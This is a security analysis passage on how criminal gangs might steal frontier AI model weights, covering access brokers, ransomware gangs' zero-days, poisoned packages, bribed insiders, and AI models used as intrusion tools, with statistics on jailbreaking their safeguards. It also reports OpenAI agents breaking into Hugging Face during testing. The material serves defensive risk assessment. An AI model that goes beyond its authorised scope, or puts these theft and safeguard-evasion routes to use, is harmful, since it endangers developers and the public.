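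The average asking price in this sample was $113,275, compared with about $2,700 a year earlier. Most of the increase probably comes from a change in the sample. The security company Rapid7 added two forums to the three it had previously covered, and one of the new forums had by far the highest prices. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* attributes the high average to a small number of very large listings on that forum. On the other new forum, which is invitation-only, the average price was almost $6,400, for victims with an average claimed revenue of about $440 million. That price is a better guide to ordinary prices, although two sellers posted 78.8 per cent of the threads there.

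In the 2024 sample, 39 per cent of offers cost between $500 and $1,000, and brokers used the victim's revenue to justify their prices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. SOCRadar, another security company, says most listings cost in the low thousands of dollars, while administrator access to a large company costs five or six figures. Revenue doesn't fully explain prices, though, because on one forum that Rapid7 followed, the average price rose sixfold while the victims' average claimed revenue fell from about $314 million to $58 million.

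Even a $100,000 listing would use only a tenth of an OC3 budget. ZeroFox says brokers save customers weeks of preparation, but someone stealing weights must still use the access before the victim changes the password, then carry out the other four steps of the theft.

Domain administrator access would help the buyer move through the network, but it might not lead to the weights. AI developers typically train and run models on Linux servers or in cloud accounts, which can have separate logins. Separate logins don't stop an intruder if engineers reach those servers from office computers in the same domain. An intruder who controls one of these computers can wait for an engineer to log in and then use the engineer's access.

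### Conti's payroll

In February 2022 a Ukrainian security researcher leaked Conti's internal chats, which Gray and colleagues analysed. One manager listed 81 people on his teams, with a combined payroll of $146,294 a month, an average of about $1,800 each. The teams included 16 reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works, and four people who gathered public information. Krebs on Security (2022), an American news site, reports that staff worked staggered shifts so that someone was always on duty.

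At Conti's wages, an OC3 budget would have paid all 81 people for almost seven months. This one part of the gang was nearly as large as the 100-person group in RAND's OC4 category, at a fraction of the OC4 budget. But Gray and colleagues found that much of the work was mundane, such as keeping servers running, and Conti had none of the state resources in the OC4 definition.

Some of Conti's workers didn't know they were working for criminals. The gang recruited through ordinary job websites, and a recruiter told one developer that the employer tested security for big clients. The same story could persuade a skilled security tester that breaking into an AI company was an authorised job, though a request for a copy of the weights might make the tester suspicious.

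Conti also obtained a licence for Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing network security that its maker sells only to vetted customers. Krebs on Security reported that the gang spent $60,000 to get it, about half of which went to a legitimate company that secretly bought the licence on the gang's behalf.

The evidence that Conti bought zero-days is weaker. My TechDecisions reported that the gang bought one for the ageing browser Internet Explorer 11 in late 2020. It quoted the security researcher Chester Wisniewski, who knew of no earlier confirmed sale to a ransomware group. Motherboard found a message offering a Windows zero-day for $60,000. The security company Varonis found discussions about buying a zero-day in a Windows driver but could not determine whether it was viable.

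### What Black Basta did with exploits

Black Basta was a smaller gang that may have grown out of Conti. An anonymous source leaked a year of its chats, from September 2023 to September 2024. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) counted 49 accounts, of which 21 were active for at least 250 days. Members had fixed roles, and some lived and worked together in an office.

Black Basta's leader often relayed offers from an exploit seller. One was for a zero-day in an Ivanti remote-access product, priced at $200,000, according to eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks*. It is unclear whether the gang bought it. The price was high for a single way into a network, given that the leader separately offered a programmer $100,000 and 5 per cent of each ransom to write new ransomware.

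Black Basta also had trouble using zero-days. Keller found that the group abandoned most of its efforts, including an attack on Outlook that was hard to test. It also gave up on an attack against Juniper firewalls because it couldn't create the accounts it needed after getting in. A less experienced buyer would probably struggle even more.

Analysts disagree about whether the Black Basta gang bought an exploit for a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. Veriti's *Inside the Minds of Cybercriminals* (2025) says the gang paid $15,000 for it, while Keller says the gang offered it for sale at that price. In messages translated by Yoshikawa and colleagues, the gang's leader says he found a public exploit for the same flaw on a forum. The $15,000 figure comes from an advertisement in the chats, which doesn't show that anyone paid it.

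The gang used at least one zero-day, a flaw in Windows' error-reporting service that let an intruder gain more control over a computer they had already entered. Yoshikawa and colleagues date the gang's use of it to between December 2023 and February 2024, before Microsoft released a fix on 12 March. In late November 2023, the gang's leader told a colleague that a Windows zero-day of this general kind was available. The timing fits a purchase, but the seller may have been offering a different exploit.

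The gang relied mostly on speed. Its members discussed 14 flaws within a week of publication, and Keller found that they had a working exploit for the Palo Alto flaw within four days. VulnCheck found that they favoured known flaws with public exploit code, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Leaked ransomware chat logs offer unique insights into attack methodologies* (2025). Even a week's delay in updating a firewall is risky against such a gang.

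### Zero-days in Clop's campaigns and before ransomware

Clop has used zero-days on a much larger scale. In May 2023 it exploited one in MOVEit Transfer, a program companies use to exchange files, and copied data from the servers running it. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and over 90 million affected people. The consultancy Kroll found signs that Clop had been experimenting with ways to exploit MOVEit since 2021. This suggests that the gang found the flaw itself, or at least had known about it long before the attack. There is no public evidence that it bought the flaw.

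In 2025 Clop used a zero-day in Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use for finance, purchasing and staff records. Google dated the first known theft to August, about eight weeks before Oracle released a fix, and thought there were probably more than 100 victims. Clop's source for the exploit is uncertain. A member of ShinyHunters, another criminal group, claimed it was originally his, but nobody has confirmed this. Rapid7 also found an exploit for the flaw for sale on a criminal forum.

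The Windows log-driver case involved far fewer victims. In April 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the driver for Windows' Common Log File System. A group Microsoft calls Storm-2460 had already exploited it in attacks that went on to deploy ransomware. Microsoft reported a small number of targets in the United States, Venezuela, Spain and Saudi Arabia. Like the error-reporting flaw, this one was useful only to an attacker who already had access to the system.

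The security company Symantec found that attackers linked to another ransomware gang, Play, had also used the log-driver flaw before it was fixed. They and Storm-2460 might have had the same supplier, one group might have passed the exploit to the other, or both might have found the flaw independently. Neither company established that anyone had sold the exploit.

Zero-days are still the exception in criminal attacks. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) attributes 43.9 per cent of incidents in 2025 to valid accounts without multi-factor authentication, an extra login check beyond the password. Exploited flaws, including zero-days, accounted for 24.6 per cent. But these figures cover all victims, many of them poorly defended. An attacker targeting a well-defended company may find no easy account to steal and would need a zero-day more often.

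### Why these flaws don't lead straight to weights

A MOVEit server holds files that people have sent through it, and Oracle's software holds invoices, payrolls and supplier records. Clop could take this data without going further into the victim's network, which let it steal from many organisations in a short time. A developer's weights would be at similar risk only if someone had sent them through such a server. An assessor should ask about this, because a developer may have to share a model with a cloud company or an outside tester.

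Otherwise, the intruder would still have to carry out most of the theft, starting with finding a network connection from the business software to the systems that hold the weights. A zero-day in Oracle's software doesn't help with that, although the staff records could help the intruder choose whom to deceive or bribe.

Clop's choice of victims is also weak evidence of what it could do against a single company. Its mass attack on MOVEit began around 27 May 2023, and the software's maker released a fix on 31 May. Clop might have kept the exploit secret for much longer by using it quietly against one organisation, but it evidently expected to earn more from thousands of victims. A gang that expected a large enough price for a leading model's weights could target one company instead, but it would then need the patience and skill to work its way through that company's network.

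### Intrusions at AI companies and their suppliers

Criminals and other outsiders have gained access to AI developers' source code, customer data and unreleased models, but no non-state group is publicly known to have stolen the closed weights of a leading model.

| Target and date | Way in | What the intruders reached | Leading developer's weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not public | Discussions on an internal staff forum | No, according to press reports |
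| Mixpanel, an analytics supplier to OpenAI, November 2025 | Mixpanel's systems | Names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI business customers | No |
| Mercor, a supplier of training data, March 2026 | Poisoned software package | Company data, reportedly including source code | None reported |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Contractor's account | Use of a restricted model | None reported |
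| Mistral, May 2026 | Linked to poisoned software packages | Source code | None reported |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Not fully established | Customers' data and possibly their adapted models | None reported |

The Mercor case began with LiteLLM, a widely used package that lets software send requests to many AI models. In March 2026 TeamPCP, the group that later offered Mistral's code for sale, published two poisoned versions of the package. The group had tampered with a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, which gave it the credentials to publish under their name. The poisoned versions were available for only a few hours and copied passwords and cloud keys from computers that installed them.

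Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack. A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Such data might reveal how a developer trains its models, which is valuable to a competitor, but it doesn't include the finished weights.

A poisoned package can get into a well-defended company because the company's own staff or automated systems install it. If the package runs on a machine that can read the weights, the attacker might obtain the necessary keys immediately and skip the first two steps of a theft. TeamPCP couldn't choose exactly who would install its versions, but poisoning a package used mainly by AI companies is far more targeted than buying a random listing of network access. Developers can reduce the risk by waiting several days before installing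 new versions of outside packages, unless a version fixes a security flaw, and by keeping machines that hold weights off the open internet.

The Claude Mythos Preview incident required less technical skill. Anthropic had limited access to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using it anyway. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online address from how Anthropic had named earlier models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

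The forum members could send requests to the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could cut off their access. Temporary access might still be enough for someone who needs a dangerous model for only a few days, and rules that protect only the weights would not prevent it.

### Waiting for a listing or ordering one

Rapid7 counted 155 listings for American networks in the second half of 2025. If these were spread at random across 20,000 large companies, a total invented for illustration, any one company would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being listed in those six months. If a developer had 100 suppliers among them, the chance of at least one being listed would be about 54 per cent.

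Brokers sell access to the companies they can get into, so a careful developer should appear in listings less often than random selection would predict, and a careless supplier more often. ZeroFox notes that brokers also sell through private networks, and a seller might offer access to a famous AI company privately to a few rich customers. The lack of public listings for a developer is therefore weak evidence that nobody has access to it.

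A buyer could instead offer a reward for access to a named company. The broker would then have to break into that company, which is much more like hack-for-hire. Ordinary listings are cheap because brokers can take whichever victims are easiest. Their average price of $6,400 doesn't indicate what access to a leading AI developer would cost, or whether anyone could supply it.

A gang would gain more by waiting for useful access to come up for sale than by making a large offer for it. According to eSentire, Black Basta attacked widely and then looked for valuable victims among the networks it had entered. Its attack on the American hospital network Ascension in May 2024 may have begun with a poorly protected remote-access point that a member had found six months earlier. A gang could similarly watch for access to an AI developer's suppliers. Twenty purchases at $6,400 each would cost $128,000,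 leaving most of an OC3 budget to pay the people who would try to get from the supplier's network into the developer's.

An assessor should assume that a well-funded gang can buy access to one of a developer's suppliers, but should not assume that it can buy access to the developer itself. The developer can limit what a gang could do with a supplier's access by giving suppliers no accounts that can read model weights and no network connections to the machines that hold them.

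## Bribed and recruited insiders

A thief can also get help from someone who works for the AI developer or one of its suppliers. An insider has a valid login, so copying files with it can look like ordinary work. Insiders may know which servers hold the weights, what the security team watches and who can authorise a transfer. They can approve a login prompt or a colleague's request for access, or walk into the building and plug in a device. An exploit may provide access, but not this knowledge, authority or physical presence.

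Criminals have offered insiders anything from a few hundred dollars to $1 million. Some of the smaller sums equaled weeks or months of the recipients' wages. A well-paid AI researcher would have much less reason to accept, so a thief would probably do better to approach lower-paid staff or use something other than money.

### Why insiders help

Some insiders take bribes or give in to threats. Others take the job intending to betray their employer. Still others decide on their own to steal, perhaps out of ambition, anger or conviction, and then look for a buyer, as Peter Williams seems to have done with his employer's exploits.

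A recruiter can turn a willing insider into a coerced one by persuading them to commit a seemingly small breach, such as copying one file, and then threatening to report them unless they do more. RAND also points out that recruiters can hide who they are and what they want. They can pay an employee to "try out" a product that is really malware, so the employee never realises that the payment is a bribe. Such deception helps terrorist organisations most, since few people would knowingly work for one.

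Outsourced staff often earn less than a developer's own employees and may feel less loyalty to the developer, which also has less control over their hiring. But they usually have narrower access. A support agent, for example, may see customers' records but should have no way to read model weights.

### Recorded offers

| Insider | What the criminals wanted | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla employee, 2020 | Malware installed on the network | $500,000 or $1 million offered | Employee reported the offer |
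| US telecoms staff, 2021 | Help from inside the company | Up to $20,000 a week offered | No confirmed payment at this rate |
| Coinbase support agents, 2024–2025 | Customer records | Allegedly $200 a photograph | More than 69,000 customers affected |
| Brazilian IT worker, 2025 | Login details | Under $3,000, according to police | About $100 million lost |
| BBC reporter, 2025 | Login details and a security code | $55,000 deposit and 25% of a ransom offered | Reporter told the BBC's security team |
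| CrowdStrike insider, 2025 | Access to the network | $25,000, according to the hackers | CrowdStrike fired the insider and denies a breach |

The recruiter in the Tesla case made an unusual personal effort. Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, contacted an employee he had met years earlier, travelled to the United States and spent several days with him in Nevada. The Justice Department's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020) says Kriuchkov promised to pay the employee $1 million once the malware was in place and gave him a phone to use. Kriuchkov's group planned to copy the company's data and threaten to publish it. Fortune (2020) reported that the group hoped to extort $4 million, so it was prepared to spend up to a quarter of the proceeds on the bribe.

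The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten months, most of which he had already served. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*, the judge put the offer at $500,000 and did not address the higher figure. The lower figure is still half of an OC3 budget.

The extortion group Lapsus$, several of whose members were teenagers, advertised publicly for insiders. In March 2022 it posted a message seeking employees of telephone companies, call centres, hosting firms and software companies, including Microsoft and Apple. It said it wanted remote access to the companies' networks rather than data. Krebs on Security reported that a member had earlier offered staff at three US telephone companies up to $20,000 a week. Microsoft, one of the group's victims, said that in some cases the group had got in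 through employees it recruited at target companies or their suppliers.

An advertisement avoids one of the main risks of approaching employees individually, which is that one of them reports the offer. To use invented numbers, if one employee in 50 would accept a bribe and 30 per cent of those who refused would tell their employer, a recruiter approaching staff one at a time would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding a willing employee before someone reported the offer. If one in ten would accept and 10 per cent of the others would report it, the chance would be about 53 per cent. A developer can therefore make recruitment much harder by encouraging staff to report offers, even if it can't tell who would accept one.

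Bribery worked on a large scale at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. Coinbase (2025) told the US securities regulator that someone had paid several support contractors or employees outside the United States to collect customer data. The data included names, addresses and images of identity documents, but no passwords or private keys. The criminals could use it to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay. Coinbase estimated that repairs and refunds would cost $180 million to $400 million.

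*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit against TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employed support agents in India. The complaint alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account and that one agent sometimes took 200 photographs in a day. It also alleges that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, including team leaders. TaskUs disputes this and says it found only two employees who stole data. However, Fortune (2025) reported that the company laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase at the same site.

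These agents earned less than $5,000 a year, according to White, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry. At the alleged price, one photograph would have earned an agent about two weeks' pay. If the criminals really paid for 200 photographs in a day, the agent would have earned $40,000, more than eight years' wages. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive said that police in India had arrested a former support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

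Photographing a screen leaves no copied file for network monitoring to catch, but it is far too slow for stealing weights. If each photograph captured 5,000 characters, one terabyte would take 200 million photographs, or more than 2,700 years at 200 a day. An insider at an AI company could still photograph passwords, network diagrams or a model's design.

In the Brazilian case, police say an IT worker at C&M Software, which connects banks to the country's payment system, sold his login details to hackers and then helped them further. They say he received 15,000 reais in total, or under $3,000. The hackers used his access to steal about $100 million. The size of the bribe was therefore almost no guide to the value of what the hackers could reach with it, and a developer should be more concerned about what each login can reach.

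### The offer to a BBC reporter

In *You'll never need to work again*, Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, describes how someone claiming to represent the Medusa ransomware gang tried to recruit him in July 2025. The recruiter offered him 15 per cent of any ransom in return for access to his work computer, later raised the share to 25 per cent, and predicted a ransom in the tens of millions. Tidy played along after talking to a senior editor.

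The recruiter offered to put 0.5 bitcoin, then about $55,000, on deposit at a criminal forum as a guarantee. A deposit helps both sides reach a deal, because an insider who has already handed over a login cannot sue a gang that refuses to pay. The rest of the promise was much less certain. FinCEN counted only $23.5 million in payments linked to Medusa over three years, so a single ransom in the tens of millions could have exceeded that total.

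Tidy had no high-level access to the BBC's systems, and he suspects Medusa's recruiter mistook him for a technical employee. When he stalled, someone flooded his phone with login approval requests, hoping he would accept one by mistake or to make them stop. The BBC then disconnected him from its systems. The attempt failed, but a gang could approach many employees this way from abroad, without the travel that exposed Kriuchkov to arrest.

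The recruiter claimed that insiders had helped the gang attack a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider. Nobody has confirmed this, and the recruiter had a reason to make such deals sound common. Successful bribes are less likely to become public than refused ones, so we can't tell from the known cases how often employees accept.

### An insider at a security company

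CrowdStrike, which sells intrusion-detection software, found that an insider had shared pictures of his screen. It told Information Age that it had dismissed him in October 2025 and passed the case to the police. According to Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters*, the company did not say whether he was an employee, a contractor or a partner.

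The Stack reports that the hackers claimed to have offered the insider $25,000 for access and received login cookies as well as pictures, but said CrowdStrike caught him before they could use the cookies. CrowdStrike says its systems were never compromised. If the hackers' version is right, the company's monitoring stopped the attack just in time. Either way, working for a security company did not keep him from helping criminals.

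### Workers with false identities

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, mainly to earn money for the state. A worker typically applies under a stolen identity. The employer sends a laptop to an accomplice in the United States, who keeps it running so that the worker can control it from abroad. Christina Chapman hosted such laptops in her Arizona home. US prosecutors said her scheme involved more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

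KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise security threats, hired one of these workers in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He passed four video interviews and a background check by using a real American's identity and an altered photograph. The company noticed him when his new laptop began loading malware, and it isolated the machine that evening. It said he obtained no data. The company's monitoring and the limited access it gave new staff protected it after the hiring checks failed.

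In June 2025, US prosecutors described a more damaging case at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Someone abroad used a remote worker's laptop to reach export-controlled technical files. So workers hired this way can steal secrets as well as collect wages.

A state runs this scheme, so it isn't direct evidence of what a gang can do. North Korea can train candidates for years, keep them out of reach of foreign police and wait for one of them to get a useful job. RAND considers placing candidates more expensive than bribery, though a state can reuse trained candidates because many employers look for similar skills. A gang could still copy parts of the method. Criminals already sell stolen identities, and Chapman was a private individual, not an intelligence officer. If the candidate can do the job, the salary would also cover some of the gang's costs.

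At a careful developer, a new remote engineer would still be far from having access to the weights. The gang would have to wait for a transfer or promotion, and the candidate would have to keep up the false identity with colleagues until then. Requiring everyone with access to weights to work on site and show identity documents in person would make this much harder, although it wouldn't stop someone who applied under their own name.

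### Insider theft at AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented insider theft at an AI company. Starting in May 2022, he copied more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account. The files covered the design of Google's chips and networking equipment, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The charges did not include theft of model weights.

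Ding avoided detection for about a year by pasting text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. He also had a colleague scan his entry badge in the United States so he would appear to be at the office while he was in China. His method worked because documents are small and easy to convert. Copying terabytes of weights through a laptop would take much longer and be much easier to notice, so his success is better evidence that research secrets are vulnerable than that weights are.

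While still at Google, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, which offered him about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He later founded his own AI company in China. Nobody seems to have paid him a large bribe. An outsider may therefore get secrets by offering a career or a stake in a business, without ever offering to buy them.

High pay does not rule out theft either. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential information about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. According to the complaint, he had recently sold about $7 million of xAI shares. These are allegations in a civil case, and they concern a move to a competitor rather than a sale to criminals.

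In February 2026 US prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing secrets about processors from Google and other technology companies. They allege that one of them photographed a work computer's screen the night before travelling to Iran. This case also concerned chip designs rather than model weights.

However, people with authorised copies have leaked weights. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. When a Mistral model leaked in early 2024, the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak is known to have involved a bribe. A developer's insider risk therefore includes people at partners, customers and testing organisations who can copy the weights, as well as its own staff.

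### What an offer would have to exceed

Senior staff at leading AI companies would find most of the recorded bribes small. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. At that rate, the $25,000 that hackers say they offered the CrowdStrike insider equals about six days of stock pay, Medusa's deposit about 13 days, and the $1 million promised in the Tesla case eight months.

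An employee who cared only about money would compare the bribe with what they stand to lose. Suppose a researcher expects to earn $6 million over the next four years and sees a 50 per cent chance of being caught and losing it all. The bribe would have to exceed $3 million, before any compensation for the risk of prison. That is three times an OC3 budget, but a gang with an OC4 budget could pay it.

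The bribe needed is much lower for other people who might have access to the weights, such as data-centre technicians and IT support staff. A technician on $80,000 a year, with the same chance of getting caught, would need an offer of more than $160,000. An OC3 group could pay that and still have most of its money left. Debts or gambling losses can make even a well-paid person easier to bribe. A high average salary therefore does little to protect a developer if one poorly paid technician can copy the weights alone.

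A gang could also offer a share of the proceeds, which costs it nothing upfront. For a leading model, 25 per cent of a ransom or sale might be worth more than the researcher's pay. But the insider would have to believe that someone will pay for the weights and that the gang will then hand over the promised cut. The theft could also wipe out the insider's shares in the developer if it destroyed the company's value.

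### Ideology, grievance and threats

An insider who believes in a cause may help without being paid. Aum Shinrikyo reportedly got into Mitsubishi's research centre with the help of a member who worked there. Rajib Karim, a software engineer at British Airways, exchanged messages with the al-Qaeda preacher Anwar al-Awlaki about using his job to help attack the airline. A British court sentenced Karim to 30 years in prison in 2011. Al-Awlaki did not need the money or hackers of an OC3 group to find an insider.

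RAND notes that a recruiter can also adapt a false story to any strong views an AI company's employee has about AI. Someone who thinks the company is too secretive might respond to a fake transparency campaign, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to a fake plan to slow it down. A gang could use either story to get information or access from an employee who would never knowingly help criminals.

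Anger at an employer can have the same effect. Joshua Schulte, a programmer at the CIA, gave a large collection of the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing material from it in 2017. Prosecutors said he wanted revenge after disputes with colleagues and managers. WikiLeaks did not have to outbid his salary to get the tools, and a gang would not have to outbid the salary of an equally angry engineer at an AI company.

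Threatening an insider can cost even less than bribing one. RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them, or threaten their family. Some criminals already use violence against people in the technology industry. In January 2025, kidnappers in France cut off a finger of David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, while demanding a ransom.

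Coercion works better for stealing cryptocurrency than for stealing model weights. A victim can transfer cryptocurrency in minutes while the attacker is still in the room. An engineer would probably have to go back to work and copy a huge file, which gives them time to ask for help. An AI developer can encourage them to do so by giving staff a confidential way to report threats and by protecting the family of anyone who reports one.

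### Insiders in RAND's levels

Experts consulted by RAND in 2024 disagreed widely about how easily different attackers could bribe or extort insiders or plant job candidates, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for stealing research know-how rather than weights, experts rated recruitment and similar methods as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

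RAND counts ordinary insiders among OC3 attackers, and reducing the risk from them is a key goal of SL3. So if one engineer, bribed by a gang, stole the weights from a developer that claimed to meet SL3, the first question would be whether the developer had really reached SL3. Aiming for SL4 would not help a company that had not implemented SL3 measures such as requiring a second person to approve sensitive access.

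A gang that recruits a senior engineer is harder to classify, because OC3 covers skilled outsiders and insiders separately, while this gang has professional hackers, money and inside access at once. SL3 calls for an outside team to test the company against insider threats. An assessor should check that these tests have included an insider working with skilled hackers, because a developer that can stop each alone may not be able to stop both together.

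## AI models used as intrusion tools

A gang that can't find or afford skilled hackers might use an AI model instead. In British government tests, the strongest models took over a fairly well-protected simulated company network without human help, for a few hundred dollars a run. But the testers used versions without the usual safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. The models that a gang can run freely are several months behind the strongest ones.

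A gang can get a model in three ways. One is to download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run.

| Source | What a gang gets | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, used despite its safeguards | The strongest models, running on the developer's machines | Refusals, monitoring and account closures |
| Open-weight model, run privately | A somewhat weaker model that nobody else monitors | The model's own ability, and the machines to run it |
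| Criminal service | Usually one of the other two, resold | Dishonest sellers and unreliable quality |

### Results in simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines with known weaknesses. A model must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the simulation mostly tests the second step of a weight theft, moving through the network.

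In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

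Both networks were poorly defended, so AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers the hardest so far. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way to break in. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, administrators use a dedicated computer, and software on the machines blocks suspicious activity. The model starts without any login and has to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows computers.

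| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

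The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and leave out one run that an unrelated fault cut short. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the success rates of the two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less than their counts in the table. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is much too large to be due to chance.

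Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for a GPT-6.2 Astra run. At that price, an OC3 budget of $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs. A gang that could use such a model freely would have much less need to hire people who know how to move through a Windows network.

AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, based on the time human experts would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. The estimate is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more. But AISI's slower estimate from November 2025, a doubling every eight months, would still make a two-year-old risk assessment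 badly out of date.

### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody to investigate alerts or shut an intruder out. In The Last Ones, there was no penalty for a model that set off alarms. A real intruder has to stay hidden or finish before the defenders react. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that the Zero Energy result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

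A separate test suggests that models have improved less at evading detection than at breaking into networks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52 per cent on evading detection, compared with 51 per cent for Sol. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one.

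A setup error also made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no logins. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether they could have broken in from the internet. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored passwords, because they did not work well in the simulation.

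The model's goal was to recover one administrator's scrambled password, a tiny piece of data. Even a perfect score therefore leaves two steps of a theft largely untested: the third, getting read access to the weights, and the fourth, copying them out. Zero Energy also tested control of Windows machines and had no Linux-based model servers or cloud accounts to break into.

Other omissions may make the results too low. AISI did not measure how much a model helps a human attacker, and it thinks human guidance or a larger budget could improve performance. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A ransomware gang would probably combine a model with its staff, who already know how to get data out of a company.

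In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, models set up to act on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. The attack shows that models can succeed outside a simulation, but a gang would still have to obtain similar models and direct them at a particular developer's weights.

### Commercial models and their safeguards

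Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking ability if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to get that rating.

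OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, first to selected organisations and then more widely. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capability. A gang with a ChatGPT subscription therefore doesn't have the tool that AISI tested.

In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to defeat the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. But an intrusion usually needs a long series of answers, and every attempt gives the provider another chance to detect the misuse and close the account. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

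Criminals can partly avoid this through LLMjacking, which means using stolen access to AI models. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a trade in stolen AI accounts and in the keys that software uses to reach a model. A stolen company account hides the criminal's identity and may give access to stronger models. A developer that places fewer restrictions on trusted customers should therefore expect thieves to target them.

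### How far open-weight models trail

A gang using an open-weight model doesn't have to worry about account closures and can remove the model's refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared such models with closed ones in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

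The estimate rests on only a few models, and AISI trusts the comparison on short tasks more than the one on simulated networks. The open models might also have done slightly better if AISI had tried harder to get the most out of them. Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in April, but GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI had tested by July, did not.

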